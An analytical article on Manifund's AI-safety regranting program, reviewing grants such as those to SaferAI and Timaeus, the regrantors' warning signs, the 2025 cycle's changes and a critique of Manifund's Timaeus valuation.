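SaferAI develops methods and standards for managing the risks of advanced AI. It also rates how well leading AI companies manage those risks, and *TIME* has covered the ratings. According to Manifund, SaferAI's leaders planned to spend the next $300,000 they raised on machine learning researchers to work on models of AI risk, more time from part-time senior staff and advisers, and a pool of research assistants. They also planned to start paying the founder and executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants. They thought SaferAI could use more than €2 million in total.

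Adam Gleave gave $100,000 in February 2025, a third of the $300,000. He had grantmaking experience as a manager of the LTFF from 2020 to 2022.

Richardson feared that SaferAI was growing too fast for its relatively inexperienced leaders. He argued that new staff and projects need managing, so money achieves less at an organisation that is also short of management than at one that lacks only money. He thought paying Campos's salary was clearly a better use of the grant than hiring junior staff. He also noted that SaferAI already had several funders in AI safety. But he did not know the team and was relying on what Gleave and SaferAI had written, and both had raised the same worry about experience. He praised SaferAI for explaining frankly in its proposal how the project might fail.

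Gleave still supported the grant and was keen to see SaferAI get more funding. He said it was one of very few policy organisations focused on AI safety to have gained any traction in the EU, and the only one he could think of in France, which he considered a crucial country. He also said that, for reasons he did not explain, SaferAI could not take money from Open Philanthropy, which greatly limited its funding options.

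This answers the point about other funders well. SaferAI cannot approach the field's largest donor, so $100,000 from a regrantor is harder for it to replace than it would be for Epoch AI. It answers the worry about growth less well, since being the only such group in France does not make SaferAI easier to manage. Being the only such group does make waiting more harmful, though. Richardson suggested that SaferAI might become a stronger candidate once it could absorb more money, but a group short of managers may need money to hire them.

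Richardson wrote about two months after the grant, too early to tell whether the new hires had helped or had overstretched the leadership. That is still unclear, as is how much of SaferAI's later work depended on Gleave's money.

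## What Manifund concluded and what it changed

In its spring 2025 review, Manifund held regrants to a higher standard than doing some good. Jesse Richardson, who wrote the verdicts, looked for early-stage projects that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and that a regrantor was unusually well placed to judge. His model was the first grant to Timaeus, in 2023, because it let donors benefit from what Evan Hubinger knew privately from mentoring the team's founder.

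Manifund had given its new regrantors similar advice in its 2025 announcement, which said that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to a project that the regrantor finds through their own network before the large funders hear of it. "Small" refers to the recipient, because an organisation that has raised $1 million or more probably has a public record and fundraising staff, so large funders should already know about it. Manifund was therefore less excited by Hubinger's grant to the MATS programme than by his grants to the researchers he mentored there. Fast grants pay for things that cannot wait, such as computing, travel or an exceptional hire. Manifund preferred to leave yearly budgets to Open Philanthropy and the SFF, which are slower but have far more money.

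A useful grant can fail this test, as Austin Chen explained by comparing grants to start-up investments. An angel investor backs a company before others believe in it, and that money may decide whether the company gets started. Once the company has raised its Series A, usually its first large round of venture capital, other investors have already judged it and one more investment makes little difference. To Chen, the three doubtful grants looked like extra investments made after a Series A. Even if Epoch AI, CAIS and SaferAI spent the money well, other funders already knew their quality, so a regrantor's endorsement told those funders little.

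SaferAI is a partial exception because it could not take Open Philanthropy's money. Manifund accepts that Open Philanthropy sometimes sees a good project but cannot fund it, for example because of the risk to its reputation.

The test also gives regrantors conflicting aims. Manifund does not want them to pay for what Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway, but a good angel investor looks for companies that larger investors will want later. Timaeus went on to raise money from several large funders. Richardson thought it would probably have done so without the regrants, but he credited them with an earlier start and more financial security. So even in Manifund's favourite case, the main effect was probably that the work started a few months earlier.

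### Four warning signs

Chen noticed that each of the doubtful grants was for $100,000 or more, went to an established organisation with plenty of money, and came from an extraordinarily busy regrantor acting alone.

He did not want to turn these signs into rules. A regrantor is sometimes right to spend a whole budget on one bet, and an organisation with a good record can sometimes use extra money better than a new one. Most regrants have only one regrantor behind them, and waiting for a second can lead to funder chicken, where each funder waits for another to commit first. Chen remembered this happening with Timaeus and with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for scheming.

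Chen thought busy regrantors were usually busy because they were competent and well connected. Famous regrantors also make it easier for Manifund to raise money, though he did not want to give that too much weight. Leopold Aschenbrenner had been especially helpful with fundraising. In *What happened to impact markets?*, Chen recalls that Aschenbrenner first suggested that Manifund take up regranting, and then introduced it to a donor in 2023.

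Chen drew the four signs from three grants, so their fit with those three proves little. The WMDP benchmark is a better check, because Manifund now counts it among its successes. Dan Hendrycks made that $190,000 grant alone while running CAIS, so it had at least two of the signs and probably three. But two students ran the project, so the recipient was not an established organisation. This suggests that regrantors should worry most about how easily the recipient could raise the money elsewhere. One example cannot settle this, but that sign also bears most directly on counterfactual effect.

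Chen had once been open to a firmer rule for large grants. In a comment on Manifund's 2023 launch post, a former member of the LTFF described how that fund votes on proposals. Chen replied that voting made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000, but that he leaned towards speed for grants under about $20,000. The three largest 2024 grants were each for at least $100,000, and each went ahead on one regrantor's recommendation.

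### How much the review can show

Richardson covered only six projects, while Manifund's dashboard lists roughly 185 regrants from before April 2025, counting each regrantor's contribution to a project separately. He was new to the staff and unsure of his verdicts, and he opened the review with an appeal for donors. He also picked grants that Manifund already liked or doubted instead of sampling at random, so they are weak evidence about the typical regrant.

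Richardson's review did not compare the regrants with similar projects that no regrantor funded, or with LTFF grants of the same size, so he could not tell whether regrantors choose better than a committee. To judge the effect on Timaeus, he relied partly on its founder, Jesse Hoogland, who was "pretty sure" that the regrants helped to win later funding. Hoogland is a better source on when his team could start work than on why the SFF made its decision.

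Manifund's criticisms are easier to trust than its praise, because it had little to gain from questioning the grants of well-known regrantors in a post meant to attract donors, and it printed Hendrycks's objection. It was less careful in 2026, when it told people who might fund their own regranting that Chen's post about Gavin Leech's review of the field had led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest of the project. Coefficient Giving, which was still called Open Philanthropy when it paid, contributed only $5,000 of the $17,000 that arrived after the regrants.

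There is little outside criticism, and most of it is in comments on the 2023 launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The former LTFF member preferred funding sizeable organisations to tiny ones, nearly the reverse of Manifund's later test. They thought start-ups can justify spending heavily on talent because a few will grow enormously, which eventually requires large organisations. They also thought much of the value in grantmaking came from funding relationships that last three to ten years or more, and they wanted someone to follow up with grantees. This is a reasonable challenge to the angel-investor comparison, because early grants will produce few large successes if nobody helps promising groups through the awkward stage that SaferAI had reached.

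Outsiders have also praised the model. Guillem Lajara, who helps allocate a charitable fund, thought Manifund's system more valuable for AI safety than the committee-run funds he had considered. He reasoned that nobody knows what works in AI safety, and that the field has no clear intervention to scale up, whereas malaria has mosquito nets. He planned to choose which regrantor to support every three or four months, based on recent grants and track records, though that is a short time in which to judge research.

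### More regrantors in 2025

Manifund announced its 2025 cycle shortly before publishing the review, so the review did not cause the changes, though both reflect the same thinking. It had raised $2.25 million and named ten regrantors, with more to follow. It wanted people who could spend at least five hours a month on regranting and whose jobs brought them good leads, and it mostly avoided existing grantmakers. Chen described the plan as more regrantors in more fields, each with a smaller budget.

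The table compares the two cycles. The 2025 figures in the last four rows are rounded and come from Manifund's dashboard. They include a few grants made with money left over from 2024.

| | 2024 round | 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 6 announced | 10 announced, 13 in the end |
| Average budget | About $267,000 | About $160,000 |
| Total granted | About $1 million | $2.0 million |
| Number of grants | At least 42 | 146 |
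| Median grant | About $5,000 | About $6,500 |
| Share of money in grants of $100,000 or more | About 55% | About 25% |

The typical grant hardly changed, because most regrants were already small in 2024, but large grants took up a much smaller share of the money. Regrantors also funded big projects together more often. Five of them gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for superintelligent AI. Richardson had wanted this kind of shared judgment for Epoch AI's $200,000.

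Spending was still concentrated among a few regrantors. Neel Nanda gave about $450,000 and Joel Becker about $350,000, together 40% of the total. Even excluding his leftover funds, Nanda gave away more than his whole 2024 budget. Three of the ten regrantors announced at the start do not appear in the list of grants, although Manifund had looked for people with time to regrant.

Some of the money also went to well-known organisations. Four regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, though he said he had meant to use his budget for individuals who study scheming by AI models. Another, Thomas Larsen, pointed out that Lightcone could not get money from many of the usual sources. Adam Gleave gave much the same defence for SaferAI.

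Gleave, Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner, who made the three doubtful grants, do not appear among the 2025 grants, and Manifund has not explained why. However, Manifund's 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors includes all three. Manifund named AI Frontiers as one of two results of Hendrycks's regranting but offered no new evidence about its effect. It also wrote that quite busy people can be great regrantors, and that it now wanted to invite professional grantmakers, including some from Coefficient Giving.

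### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund made its boldest claim about its results in a 2026 fundraising post for the next cycle. It valued its first-round grant of $143,000 to Timaeus at $7.6 million, which is 53 times the grant's size and more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date, $5.2 million. The estimate comes from Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), which treats Timaeus like a start-up and its donors like shareholders.

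Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, mostly from Manifund's regrantors and the SFF. In June 2026 it announced it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute. To be conservative, Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million, which is about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023.

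Manifund says it treats all donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes that donors buy the same fraction of the organisation every year. The second assumption greatly affects the result. If the 2023 donors had bought a tenth of Timaeus for $600,000, the whole organisation would have been worth $6 million. A tenth sold for $32 million in 2026 would make it worth $320 million, or 53 times as much. But if the 2026 donor had bought half for the same price, Timaeus would be worth only $64 million, about 11 times its 2023 value.

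The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, earlier investors own a smaller part of it, and Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold a tenth of itself each year, the regrantors' stake would be worth about $5.6 million; at a fifth each year, the stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the budget it is supposed to repay. The claim also fails if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant.

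Manifund is right to compare one success with its whole budget, because hits-based giving has to pay for the failures too. The bigger problem is that later fundraising does not measure impact. The $160 million is money for Resolution to spend, and it is some evidence of quality because it shows that one large funder expects good work from the team. It is weaker evidence than a successful start-up's valuation, because many investors compete to set that valuation and the company's profits eventually show whether they were right. A single funder decided on the $160 million before most of the work it was funding had happened.

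The multiple is also not evidence that regrantors choose better than other funders. The SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 in 2023, and by the same method that grant would now be worth about $24 million. Both funders chose well. The calculation also ignores counterfactual effect. A donor has changed much less if someone else would have paid, whereas a shareholder earns the same return whether or not the company could have found another investor.

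Manifund makes a better argument in the same post, because it at least tries to value the months that Timaeus gained from the regrant. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If so, helping a safety project start three months sooner could be very valuable. However, the forecast is speculative, and three months in 2023 may be worth less than three months at such a turning point.

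Chen says he hopes such demonstrations with "fake dollars" will persuade donors that Manifund judges impact better than anyone else. He admits that its small experiments with impact markets, in which early backers of a successful project would earn a real return, did not work out. One reader of the Timaeus post suggested a simpler way to reward early backers. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, then $50,000 of the second grant could go back to the small funder. Regrantors would then have a reason to back projects that larger funders were likely to want, instead of holding back.

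### The 2026 list of successes

In the fundraising post, Manifund also described six successes. It had asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool, to rank its regrants with hindsight, and it picked the top five and the eighth.

| Recipient | Sum | Date | From the 2024 budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | August 2023 | No |
| Rob Long, research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | October 2023 | No |
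| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom, interpretability tools | $27,500 | July 2023 | No |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | January 2024 | Probably not |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | September 2023 to August 2024 | About $20,000 |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | August to December 2023 | No |

One of the six dates entirely from 2024, and another dates partly from that year. The WMDP grant most likely used first-round money, so the 2024 round's share is Hubinger's $20,000 for ChinaTalk, less than 3% of the $741,000 in the table.

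Part of the gap is because later grants have had less time to produce results. Timaeus took almost three years to become part of Resolution. But even the last of the 2024 grants were more than a year old when Manifund made the list, and many were about two years old. Manifund was already praising Timaeus and ChinaTalk less than two years after their first regrants. The 2024 round was also about half the size of the first, so at the same success rate it would be expected to produce two or three successes instead of six. A shortfall of two or three could easily be chance, but the list gives donors almost no evidence about the 2024 round.

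One grant on the list, from Becker to Long, is a very good example of what regranting is for. Long, an expert on AI consciousness, had ideas for experiments and good connections at the leading AI companies, but was unsure whether to ask them for a desk and access to their models. Becker gave him $7,200 for five weeks of his time so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. Few large funders would have noticed such a small need. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and ran welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. By contrast, Manifund found the Apollo Research grants less exciting than some of the others because they followed $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the SFF.

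### Part-time and professional grantmakers

Donors have asked Manifund why they should trust people who make grants in their spare time over a foundation with full-time staff. Manifund replied that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Every grantmaker has limited contacts and expertise, so a large group of part-timers will notice opportunities that a small professional staff would miss. Manifund also thinks it can add regrantors more easily than a foundation can hire and manage staff. Regranting also trains people. Becker, for example, began as a regrantor in 2023, and by 2025 he was working at METR, which evaluates AI models.

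The first argument is stronger for small budgets than for the much larger ones of the 2024 round. Nanda, Kidd and Gleave had about a third of their money left when the next cycle began, which suggests that they lacked either the time or good enough ideas to spend it. The argument also depends on regrantors using their special knowledge. A part-time regrantor who gives $200,000 to an organisation that every professional grantmaker already knows is not helping them find new opportunities.

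It can be hard to tell who has such knowledge. Becker had expected his unusually large professional network and his experience choosing people for a fellowship to give him an advantage, but in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he wrote that he had been "pretty wrong about my edge". He still made some of Manifund's best-regarded grants, so a regrantor's record may be a better guide than their own view of their strengths. Manifund's plan for 2026 relies on such records. With $2 million, it would start 10 to 15 regrantors on $100,000 each and give more to those whose grants looked exciting.
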